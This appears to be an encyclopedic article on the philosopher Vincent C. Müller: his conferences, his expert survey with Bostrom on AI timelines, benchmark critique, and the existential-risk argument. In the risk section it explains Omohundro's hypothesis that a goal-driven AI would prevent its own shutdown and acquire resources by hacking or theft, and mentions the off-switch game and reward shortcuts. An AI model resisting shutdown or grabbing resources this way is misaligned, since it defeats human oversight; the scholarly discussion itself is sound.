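# Vincent C. Müller's work on AI ethics, AI risk and the philosophy of AI

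## Vincent C. Müller, his website and his conferences

Vincent C. Müller is a German philosopher who works on the philosophy and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He holds a chair at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg and directs its Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR). He and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed experts on when machines would match people at most jobs. He and Michael Cannon, then his doctoral student, wrote a paper against the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. He keeps his papers, edited books and drafts on his personal website, sophia.de, and has organised a series of conferences on the philosophy and theory of AI since 2011.

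### Career

Müller studied philosophy, with cognitive science, linguistics and history, at Marburg, Hamburg, London and Oxford. His early work was on realism, the question of whether the world has a structure independent of what people say or think. In 1993 he edited and translated a German collection of essays by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, *Von einem realistischen Standpunkt* ("From a realist point of view"). The essays date from 1973 to 1992 and lead up to Putnam's "internal realism", the view that the question of what exists has an answer only within some scheme of concepts. Müller still lists Putnam among his research interests, and his later writing keeps some of that outlook. In a 2018 paper he discusses the "extended mind thesis", the claim that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind. He argues that its supporters are proposing a way to use the word "mind"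 and haven't discovered anything.

He received his doctorate from Hamburg in 1999, when he was already teaching at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece. He stayed on the staff there until 2019, and during that time held fellowships at Princeton (2005–6), Oxford (2011–15) and Leeds (from 2016). He also coordinated EUCog, a European network of researchers on artificial cognitive systems, from Thessaloniki through two rounds of EU funding between 2009 and 2014. In 2019 he became a professor at the Technical University of Eindhoven.

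In 2022 he moved to Erlangen on an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, a German research prize that brings €3.5 million and a permanent post. In *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence 2022*, the Humboldt Foundation called him a pioneer of the field and one of the few fellows of the Alan Turing Institute in London from outside computer science. It expected him to build up PAIR, which now has six postdoctoral researchers and six doctoral students working on topics that include artificial consciousness, human autonomy and the risks of AI. Soon after he arrived, Müller said in the university's interview *What AI is, what it can be and what it should be* that the three questions in the title were his research programme. He also complained that philosophy and cognitive science had traditionally been too centred on humans.

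The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) gave Müller its 2025 Covey Award, a prize for senior scholars. In *2025 Covey Award Winner*, the association's board cited his writing on AI ethics and the nature of computation, and his long service in organising the philosophers who work on these subjects.

### What is on sophia.de

The site has five plain pages: home, research, publications, teaching and activities. The home page is a short CV with a list of grants, staff and doctoral students. Most visitors will want the *Publications* page, which lists books, papers, theses and journalism. Most entries have a link to the publisher, a PDF to download and an abstract that appears when the reader hovers over a link.

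The list is broader than Müller's reputation in AI ethics would suggest. It includes a paper on gun control and a concordance to the poems of George Seferis, which he and two colleagues made by tagging about 39,000 word occurrences. Much of the rest is about what computation is. He and the roboticist Matej Hoffmann examined the popular idea that a robot's body "computes". A springy leg can steady a walking machine without a command from its controller, and researchers often describe this as the brain off-loading computation to the body. They studied four such cases in animals and robots and found that the description rarely fits, because the shape of the body usually just makes control or perception easier. Engineers use a physical body as a computer in only a few designs.

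Some of the best-known material is not on Müller's own site, sophia.de. The official text of the encyclopedia entry is on Stanford's server, while sophia.de has a PDF of the 2020 version and a file labelled "2025 draft". Stanford is the better source for the current text, since PAIR lists a second version of the entry for summer 2026. The conference pages and PT-AI's page of questionnaire results from the survey with Bostrom are on a separate site, pt-ai.org.

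Three of Müller's books have been forthcoming for some time, and his website still listed them that way in August 2026. *Can Machines Think?*, for Oxford University Press, introduces the fundamental problems of AI. *Artificial Minds*, with the philosopher Guido Löhr, is a short volume for Cambridge. Müller is also editing the *Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, which the organisers of his 2017 conference expected in 2019. The website may be out of date, because it also listed as forthcoming another edited volume that came out in 2026, but there is no sign elsewhere that *Can Machines Think?* or *Artificial Minds* has appeared.

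### General AI, superintelligence and existential risk

Three ideas come up throughout Müller's work and need a short explanation.

Most AI systems of the last century did only one thing, such as play chess. Researchers call this narrow AI. General AI would be a single system able to handle the whole range of problems that people handle, including ones its makers never thought of. The founders of the field in the 1950s aimed for general AI, but for decades most engineers set that aim aside because narrow systems worked and sold. Large language models can write, translate and program, which has made it much harder to distinguish narrow from general AI.

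A superintelligence is an artificial system whose general intelligence greatly exceeds that of humans. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at chess.

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. A future in which people could never again decide their own affairs would count, even if nobody died. This possibility is why writers on AI risk talk so much about losing control.

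### Thessaloniki 2011: Bostrom and Dreyfus

Müller held the first conference on the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) at Anatolia College on 3 and 4 October 2011. It was about what should come after classical AI. On the classical view, a mind thinks by manipulating internal symbols that represent things in the world, and any machine that runs the right program can do the same. As Müller put it in his *Introduction* (2012) to the invited papers, AI and cognitive science were, on this view, two sides of the same coin. By 2011 researchers disputed nearly every part of it. Some denied that minds need representations. Others held that intelligence depends on having a body and acting in an environment, or that it matters whether the agent is alive.

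Müller set out the options for AI as questions. Researchers could repair the classical programme, or drop the pretence of general intelligence and be content with useful products. They could also turn to embodied robots, copy the brain, or "revive neural networks in a new form". He did not choose among them, and within a few years neural networks dominated the field.

PT-AI's keynote speakers were Hubert Dreyfus, James Moor and the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, and Bostrom was among the other invited speakers. Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been the best-known critic of AI since the 1960s. He held that human skill rests on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules. PT-AI's *Program* (2011) lists his keynote as "Are we there yet? And is it what we expected?" The written version is a history of what he called first-step fallacies, in which people take early success as evidence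 that more of the same will reach the goal. Someone who climbs a hill, for example, gains height but has no reason to think that climbing further will take him to the sky.

In "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom instead starts by supposing that a machine far more intelligent than people exists, and asks how its intelligence would relate to its goals. Müller published the two papers in the same issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*. He grouped them in his introduction because both are about the old dream of a universal intelligence and about machines surpassing humans.

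Bostrom and Dreyfus do not strictly contradict each other. Bostrom's claims are conditional, and someone could accept all of them while agreeing with Dreyfus that no existing line of research leads to a superintelligent machine. They disagree about what deserves attention. If Dreyfus is right, work on the motives of superintelligent machines is premature at best. If he is wrong, his arguments give no reason to think such a machine would be safe, because they are not about what it would do. Müller seems to have sympathized with both at the time. He wrote that human-level AI had become a real possibility for discussion, adding "whatever that means" in brackets, and he agreed with Dreyfus that ignoring the basic problems on the grounds that systems keep improving is risky.

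The other talks were similarly mixed. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, spoke on whether one could copy a whole human brain into software, neuron by neuron. Marcin Miłkowski spoke on what computation cannot explain about the mind. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu wrote in their abstract that nobody could build a machine that conversed even as well as a bright toddler, which was uncontroversial in 2011. Besides the journal issue, the conference produced a book of 30 papers, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Springer.

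### Oxford, Leeds and Gothenburg

The second PT-AI conference took place at St Antony's College, Oxford, in September 2013. Müller was by then at the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre that Bostrom directed. Its topic was which conditions are necessary and which are sufficient for artificial intelligence, and how they relate to the conditions for intelligence in humans. The speakers included Daniel Dennett, who spoke on what kind of computer a brain might be, Luciano Floridi, on how people reshape the world to suit their machines, and Murray Shanahan, on consciousness.

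Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the meeting. According to the abstract in PT-AI's *Programme* (2013), he proposed replacing perfect rationality with "bounded optimality" as the theoretical basis of AI. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, which no real machine can do because working out the best action may take longer than the age of the universe. A boundedly optimal agent runs the best program that its hardware and time allow, so engineers could in principle build one.

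The papers came out in 2016 as *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, a 570-page volume that also contains the survey with Bostrom. Müller wrote in the introduction that, since the first meeting, AI had been moving away from cognitive science and its long-term risks had come to look like a worthy concern. That year he also published *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection that grew out of a separate conference on the impacts of AI.

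By the third meeting, in Leeds in November 2017, the conference themes included AI safety. PT-AI's *General Information* (2017) lists "risk to humanity & AI safety" under ethics, beside human dignity and the rights of machines. PT-AI's *Programme* (2017) shows Tom Everitt presenting "A Vision for Safe AI". He and four colleagues also analysed the "off-switch game", a mathematical model in which a robot is unsure what its owner wants and must choose between acting, shutting itself down, and leaving the decision to a human who can switch it off. Among the critics, Aaron Sloman spoke on "huge but unnoticed gaps" between AI and natural intelligence, and José Hernández-Orallo gave a keynote on "the mythical human-level machine intelligence". Other keynote speakers were Thomas Metzinger, Susan Schneider, Mark Sprevak, Yi Zeng, David Hogg and Peter Millican. In his *Editorial Note* (2018) to the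 resulting Springer volume, Müller reported that he accepted 28 of the 77 submissions as talks.

The fourth conference, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg in September 2021, was partly online. Its themes were almost the same as in Leeds, with bias, privacy and manipulation added under ethics. PT-AI's *General Information* (2021) lists an invited lecture by the philosopher of mind David Papineau, "A Philosopher's Reactions to GPT-3". OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent essays, the year before. Virginia Dignum spoke on responsible AI, Shannon Vallor on AI and truth-telling, and the biologist Michael Levin on intelligence in living things without brains. Springer published the proceedings in 2022.

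### Erlangen, Amsterdam and the journal

For the fifth meeting, in Erlangen in December 2023, Müller and his co-organisers shortened the name to Philosophy of AI (PhAI). ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and demand had risen sharply. According to the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, in *Philosophy of AI Conference (PhAI 2023)*, the conference received 181 submissions and accepted 18 per cent of them, half the rate in Leeds. The Society's call for papers, *PhAI 2023*, listed Joanna Bryson, Herman Cappelen, Marta Halina and Sven Nyholm as invited speakers. PT-AI's timetable included a paper on whether language models have beliefs and another arguing that AI ethicists are biased towards bad news. Sophia.de still marked the conference volume, *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as forthcoming.

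The organisers of the first conference had hoped to found an association, and in Erlangen they finally founded the Society, along with a journal, *Philosophy of AI*, which Müller edits with Löhr. The Society charges no membership fees, and the journal is free for readers and authors. Löhr writes in the first volume's editorial that the journal was started because existing journals cover either topics beyond AI or disciplines beyond philosophy.

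The sixth conference met in Amsterdam in October 2025, and its papers are to appear in the new journal. PT-AI's *PhAI 2025* programme lists talks by Markus Kneer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), Emily Sullivan on misleading explanations of AI decisions, and Mona Simion on whether machines can know things. Many talks were about language models, including talks on trust and delusion, on assertion, and on whether ChatGPT is "still bullshit". The conference is now held every two years, and pt-ai.org already has a menu entry for 2027.

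The journal's first volume opens with existential risk. In "AI Survival Stories", Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne split the case for doom into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will then destroy humanity, and classify the ways either could be false. Löhr also describes a dispute between Steffen Koch and Mitchell Green over whether a language model's words refer to anything. Koch says they do, because the model inherits reference from the human texts it was trained on, much as a child can talk about Aristotle by picking up the name from others. Green finds that theory of reference too contested to rely on. He would say a model uses language only to the extent that it performs certain rudimentary speech acts. Müller had addressed the underlying problem in 2015, arguing that the only sensible question about meaning in a computer is how to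 explain and reproduce the role meaning plays in behaviour.

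## The expert survey and the measurement of AI progress

In the early 2010s, some people expected superintelligence within decades and worried about it, while others dismissed the subject as science fiction. To find out how expert opinion was distributed, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013 to say when machines would be able to do most human jobs. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2040. The full paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, followed a short version published in *AI Matters* in 2014.

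### The questionnaire

Terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" were already associated with particular camps, and "human-level" intelligence tended to annoy people. Müller and Bostrom therefore coined a new term for their survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which a machine has if it "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The definition covers only what a machine can do, so respondents didn't need a view on whether machines really think.

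They wrote to four groups:

| Group | Members | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in the 2011 Thessaloniki conference | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek association for AI | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |
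| All | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Each person got an email with a personal link and up to two reminders, ten days apart. The Greek association was an exception because Müller and Bostrom had no individual addresses for its members and had to use its mailing list. Someone who belonged to two groups got one email and counted in both.

The questionnaire had four main questions. Respondents first identified the research approaches that would contribute most to HLMI, partly so that they would think about what HLMI required before estimating when it would arrive. Second, assuming that science would continue without major disruption, they gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing. They could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". Third, assuming HLMI existed, they estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within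 2 years and within 30 years. Finally, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

### Results

The first table gives the median answers on timing.

| | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance by | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
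| 90% chance by | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% | 75% |

The second gives the mean probability that each group assigned to the five outcomes for humanity.

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
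| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance, but their answers varied widely, with a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation of 153 years. The median alone doesn't show this spread. Five people who answer 2025, 2035, 2040, 2100 and 2300 have the same median as five who answer 2038, 2039, 2040, 2041 and 2042, but the mean is 2100 for the first group and 2040 for the second.

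The medians also exclude everyone who ticked "never". Only seven people did so for the 50% date, but 28, about one in six, did for the 90% date. Counting "never" as later than any year could only make the 2075 figure later.

Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That is a fair description of the AGI group, which gave this a median probability of 90%, but the median among the most cited researchers was 50%. The groups also differed on outcomes. The often-quoted 31% chance that HLMI turns out bad or extremely bad combines about 35% in the PT-AI and AGI groups with about 20% in the two technical groups.

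### Who answered

Two thirds of the answers, 115 of 170, came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The AGI group gave 42% of all answers, and its members had come to Oxford because they thought general AI was worth building now. If each group had counted equally, the 31% would have been about 28%. The selection affected the dates more. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, but the overall median was 2040 because the AGI group, which was the largest, expected the fastest progress.

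An older poll shows how much the choice of experts can affect the results. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41% of 123 participants said machines would take more than 50 years to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. That is a harder milestone than HLMI, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain all of the gap.

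People who think the question is confused may also have declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus did, and he let Müller and Bostrom print his reply, which called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. The invitation to the most cited authors probably discouraged such people further by mentioning that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, although it also urged those who found the exercise misguided to respond.

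Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group had, and the PT-AI participant expected it later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry about bias but warned that the sample was tiny. The check is also weak because the other 25 still did not respond, and theirs are the opinions in question.

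### What "most human professions" means

Müller and Bostrom admitted afterwards that they should have said what "most" meant, and whether they meant most professions or the professions in which most people work. Respondents raised other problems in comments collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. An anonymous respondent pointed out that the target is easy if "scientist" is a single profession and much harder if it is hundreds. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer wrote that the professions would have changed completely by the time HLMI arrived. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, objected that the questions seemed to compare machines with people working without tools.

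Mark Bishop, a critic of the idea that computers can think, raised the most serious problem. Someone might expect machines to match people in several separate fields by a certain year without expecting one machine to match them in all of those fields. Another respondent noted that a bundle of narrow programs, one for medical diagnosis and another for legal work, might satisfy the survey's definition without being generally intelligent. Two people who agreed entirely about the future of technology could therefore have given dates decades apart.

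"Typical human" is also unclear. Taken literally, it sets a very low standard for a profession like surgery, which a typical human cannot do at all. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession.

### Later surveys

Müller and Bostrom hoped that the questionnaire would be repeated. The nearest equivalent is a series of surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, paid respondents, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The response rate was 15%, half of Müller and Bostrom's, but the sample is probably better, because the invitation gave worried or dismissive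 researchers less to react to. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, the same as everyone else.

Grace's HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. AI Impacts defines it as AI that can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey. By 2023 it was 2047, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as a 13-year shift from the previous year's survey. So a decade after Müller and Bostrom's survey, a much larger sample gave a median only seven years later than theirs, for a harder milestone.

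The 2023 survey also shows how much wording matters. Some respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the delay to economic deployment, but the definition only requires that the machines could be built. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines that can do every task should need another 69 years to do every occupation. Müller and Bostrom asked about professions, and might have got a different date if they had asked about tasks.

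Newer dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a panel polled in April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, said 2047 on the same assumption. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would move the experts' even-odds date to between 2050 and 2065.

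Some specialists expect far faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire staff of AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They are a handful of people, and their forecast covers one occupation rather than most professions. But they expect such systems to speed up all later progress, which the larger panels seem to doubt. Researchers' attitudes have also shifted. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

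### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Müller and Bostrom knew that forecasts of AI tend to be about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made, and theirs was 27 years ahead. Müller's *In 30 Schritten zum Mond?* (2018) ("To the moon in 30 steps?") explains that people can extend existing technology for ten or fifteen years, and beyond that they can imagine that someone will have solved all the problems. The pattern isn't universal, since Grace's 2016 respondents looked 45 years ahead. But the 2023 and 2026 medians are both 24 years ahead, close to what this tendency alone would produce.

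The dates forecast in the 2012–13 survey are hard to judge so far, because respondents gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, and it did not. Their opinions about methods are easier to judge. Cognitive science ranked first, chosen by 48% of respondents, ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). Most of the progress since then has come from neural networks trained on huge datasets with fast hardware, a combination the respondents neither dismissed nor singled out.

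Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared short-term predictions with 18 months of results and found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress, though experts were the least wrong. In Grace's December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that a group of mostly junior AI professionals made median forecasts for 2025 that were largely right on benchmarks of AI research skill. Half of that group expected HLMI by 2030.

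Müller and Bostrom's main defence was that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not make well-founded predictions. AI Impacts makes a similar case for Grace's surveys, arguing that they show some people in the field are worried and that governments have to act on somebody's guess anyway. These are good reasons to do surveys, but they don't justify quoting 2040 as an estimate of when HLMI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom also gave an argument for studying the risks that doesn't depend on a survey. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress would stop or that superintelligent machines would be good for humanity.

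### HLMI and the Remote Labor Index

Researchers can now test machines directly on paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

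The index is about projects, while HLMI is about professions, so 41.3% does not mean that AI is 41.3% of the way to HLMI. A finished drawing tests only part of an architect's job, which also includes winning clients, noticing that a brief is wrong and being responsible for the building ten years later. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely, while the HLMI definition includes nurses and electricians, at least on a natural reading. In one respect the index is stricter, because it compares AI with a professional whom somebody chose to hire.

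HLMI is a threshold, and nobody has said how to test whether machines have reached it. The index gives a number that anyone can follow over time, and its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is strong evidence of fast progress at this kind of work. But a score of 51% would not mean that machines could carry out most professions, because they might complete nearly all the projects in some fields and almost none in others.

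### Müller's five assumptions

Müller's 2018 article began as a talk in Cologne in October 2017. People are bad at imagining exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that someone who doubles the length of each step can reach the moon in 30 steps. Computing power per dollar had grown about a thousandfold since 2000. Müller thought this growth was real and important, but that it would lead to human-level AI only if five assumptions held, which he expected to prove dubious.

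He doubted that intelligence is one measurable quantity. It might be like football, where one team can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the first can still lose to the third. He suggested at least two dimensions, success at a task and flexibility across tasks. His objection still holds up, since current models can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades and still do poor work on ordinary office tasks.

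He would have been surprised if AI could succeed without cognitive science, the study of how natural minds solve problems. He looks largely wrong about this. Neural networks and reinforcement learning have roots in the study of brains and animal learning, but engineers built today's models mainly by adding data, computing power and training.

Computation alone seemed to Müller clearly not enough for thinking, because a thinking system probably needs to interact with the physical world. Language models have since learned to program and prove theorems without a body, which refutes the strong form of his claim for a large part of intellectual work. Whether the same methods will be enough to do what a plumber or a footballer does is still open, and Müller thought footballers solve harder problems than chess champions.

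He was less sure whether existing techniques would scale, and his answer was "perhaps". Engineers can build an aeroplane with wings ten metres long but not a kilometre long, and learning systems might reach a similar limit. So far, the techniques have scaled. In early 2025, Todd expected four sources of progress, including larger training runs and giving models longer to think, to keep working through 2028, and all four still work.

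Müller's last doubt concerned the step from a laboratory demonstration to a product that works everywhere, which nuclear fusion has failed to make for decades. His test case was a car that needs no driver under any conditions. Driverless taxis now run in several American cities, but only in areas and conditions that their operators have approved, so his caution on this point was justified.

### The measure-target confusion

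If intelligence has several dimensions, a single score will leave something out. A benchmark is a standard test under controlled conditions, such as a fixed set of problems, that measures progress towards a goal, such as a useful robot. In *Measuring progress in robotics*, Müller (2019) described the "measure-target confusion", in which people treat the measure itself as the goal. He took the idea from Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they will distort both the number and the activity behind it.

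A senior researcher in speech recognition told Müller that shared benchmarks had helped the field enormously but had also held it back, because people designed systems for the tests and ignored anything the tests left out, such as gestures and facial expressions. An official who funded robotics complained to him about systems that performed well in demonstrations but did very little afterwards. Universities have the same problem when academics try to raise their citation counts. Müller wanted researchers to keep using benchmarks, but to improve them and combine them with real-life testing and expert judgement. He also remarked that HLMI "is not a benchmark", since it names a goal but provides no controlled test for it.

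Epoch AI has since done roughly what he recommended. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the models fully met the standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work.

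This supports Müller's claim that a benchmark score doesn't automatically transfer to other settings, but it doesn't prove the confusion itself. That would require evidence that developers had trained for the benchmarks at the expense of useful work. The gap could equally mean that the index never covered the skills in question.

In mathematics, benchmark scores did track the ability they were meant to measure. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with known answers, and the best AI score on it rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. By October AI had also solved hundreds of open problems, although Todd had expected a wide gap between solving problems like FrontierMath's and having new ideas. The benchmark may have been a better guide in mathematics than in office work because a proof is right or wrong wherever it appears.

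## The argument that superintelligent AI threatens human existence

As an editor, Müller published some of the first academic papers on the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, by both believers and sceptics. Later he and Michael Cannon argued that the standard version of the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses, but Müller has never concluded from this that people can ignore the risk.

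### *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*

In December 2012 Müller and Bostrom held a two-day conference in Oxford on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence. They attached it to the annual meeting of researchers trying to build such systems, and most of that meeting's roughly 150 attendees came to both. Nine of the talks became a journal special issue, which Müller (2014) introduced in the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. Readers downloaded its papers about 20,000 times in the first year, so the publisher suggested a book. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2016) reprinted the nine papers and added chapters by Daniel Dewey and Mark Bishop.

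In both editorials Müller argues that the subject deserves study even if disaster is unlikely. Someone who learned that their plane had a 3% chance of crashing would get off, and human extinction would be far worse than a plane crash. The comparison is a good argument for research, which is cheap. Justifying an expensive precaution such as halting AI development would take a stronger argument, and Müller picked the 3% only as an illustration.

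Müller was still uneasy about the field. Most writers assumed that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, as people are, but he wondered whether anything could have goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If not, people would owe moral treatment to any machine with goals. He warned that work on something so little understood could come to look like "theological speculation". He also thought the word "singularity", meaning the point when machines overtake people, who then lose control of events, was "pretty much discredited in academic circles", though he used it himself seven years later.

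Many of the chapters are about making general AI safe. Ben Goertzel describes a design meant to keep its benevolent goals while it learns, and Roman Yampolskiy looks for ways to stop a machine from satisfying its goal by a useless shortcut. Miles Brundage is more doubtful, and finds that the nature of ethics itself limits what giving machines a moral code can achieve. Anders Sandberg asks whether a software copy of a laboratory animal's brain could suffer. András Kornai argues that any sufficiently rational and autonomous machine will come to understand what is moral, a view close to the one Müller and Cannon later explored.

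### Omohundro, Armstrong and Bishop

In his chapter, Steve Omohundro explains how a machine with a harmless goal could become dangerous. Suppose engineers tell a computer to play chess as well as possible. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire more, and to get money to buy it. It cannot play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that too. Omohundro concludes that the chess goal "motivates harmful activities like breaking into computers and robbing banks". Almost any other goal would give a machine the same reasons, because resources and survival would help achieve it. Philosophers now call this instrumental convergence. Omohundro proposes building systems that engineers can mathematically prove to be safe, and using limited, safe systems to help develop more powerful ones.

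Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examine five famous predictions about AI and find them poor, especially the optimistic ones. One is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers expected a significant advance from one summer's work. The others come from Hubert Dreyfus, from John Searle, who argued that running a program can never amount to understanding, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and from Omohundro. Their finding is a problem for Müller, who cites his survey with Bostrom in both editorials to show that experts think human-level machines more likely than not by 2050. In 2014 he referred readers to Armstrong's paper for doubts about such estimates, but he left the reference out of the same passage in 2016.

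Bishop rejects the worry about superintelligence. He argues that computers will always lack consciousness, understanding and insight, and will remain in what CRC Press, the book's publisher, calls a state of "artificial stupidity". He would rather people worried about dangers already in sight, such as military AI. But Omohundro's chess computer only needs to pick actions that work, whether or not it feels or understands anything in Bishop's sense. That is why Bostrom set consciousness aside when he defined superintelligence. Bishop therefore has to show that machines without consciousness will also be limited in what they can do. AI's recent results count against such a limit, at least in mathematics.

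Müller took a position between the two camps. Bostrom's side had dismissed the old questions about consciousness and meaning in a footnote, while critics of AI took too little notice of its successes. He wanted the two sides to talk to each other because either could be wrong.

### The two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, took a closer look at the argument itself. The paper appeared online in 2021 and in the printed journal *Ratio* in 2022. They reconstruct the standard argument like this:

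1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

The singularity claim goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all such work would therefore design still better machines, and human intelligence would soon be "left far behind". People would then struggle to control machines much cleverer than they are.

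The orthogonality thesis comes from a paper that Bostrom presented in Thessaloniki and published in 2012. He claims that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a means to something else. "More or less" allows for odd cases, such as a brilliant agent whose goal is to be stupid. The argument needs this premise because a superintelligence that was bound to be good would not threaten anyone, even if nobody could control it.

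Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Much of the remaining support for the argument comes from instrumental convergence, which Bostrom defends in the same paper. This is the idea that machines with very different goals would all have a reason to take resources that people need. Müller and Cannon discuss this idea but leave it out of their premises.

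### Two senses of "intelligence"

An argument is valid only if its key words keep the same meaning throughout. "Every bank lends money, and the Rhine has a bank, so part of the Rhine lends money" has two true premises but an absurd conclusion, because "bank" changes meaning. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes meaning in a similar way in the argument that superintelligent AI threatens human existence.

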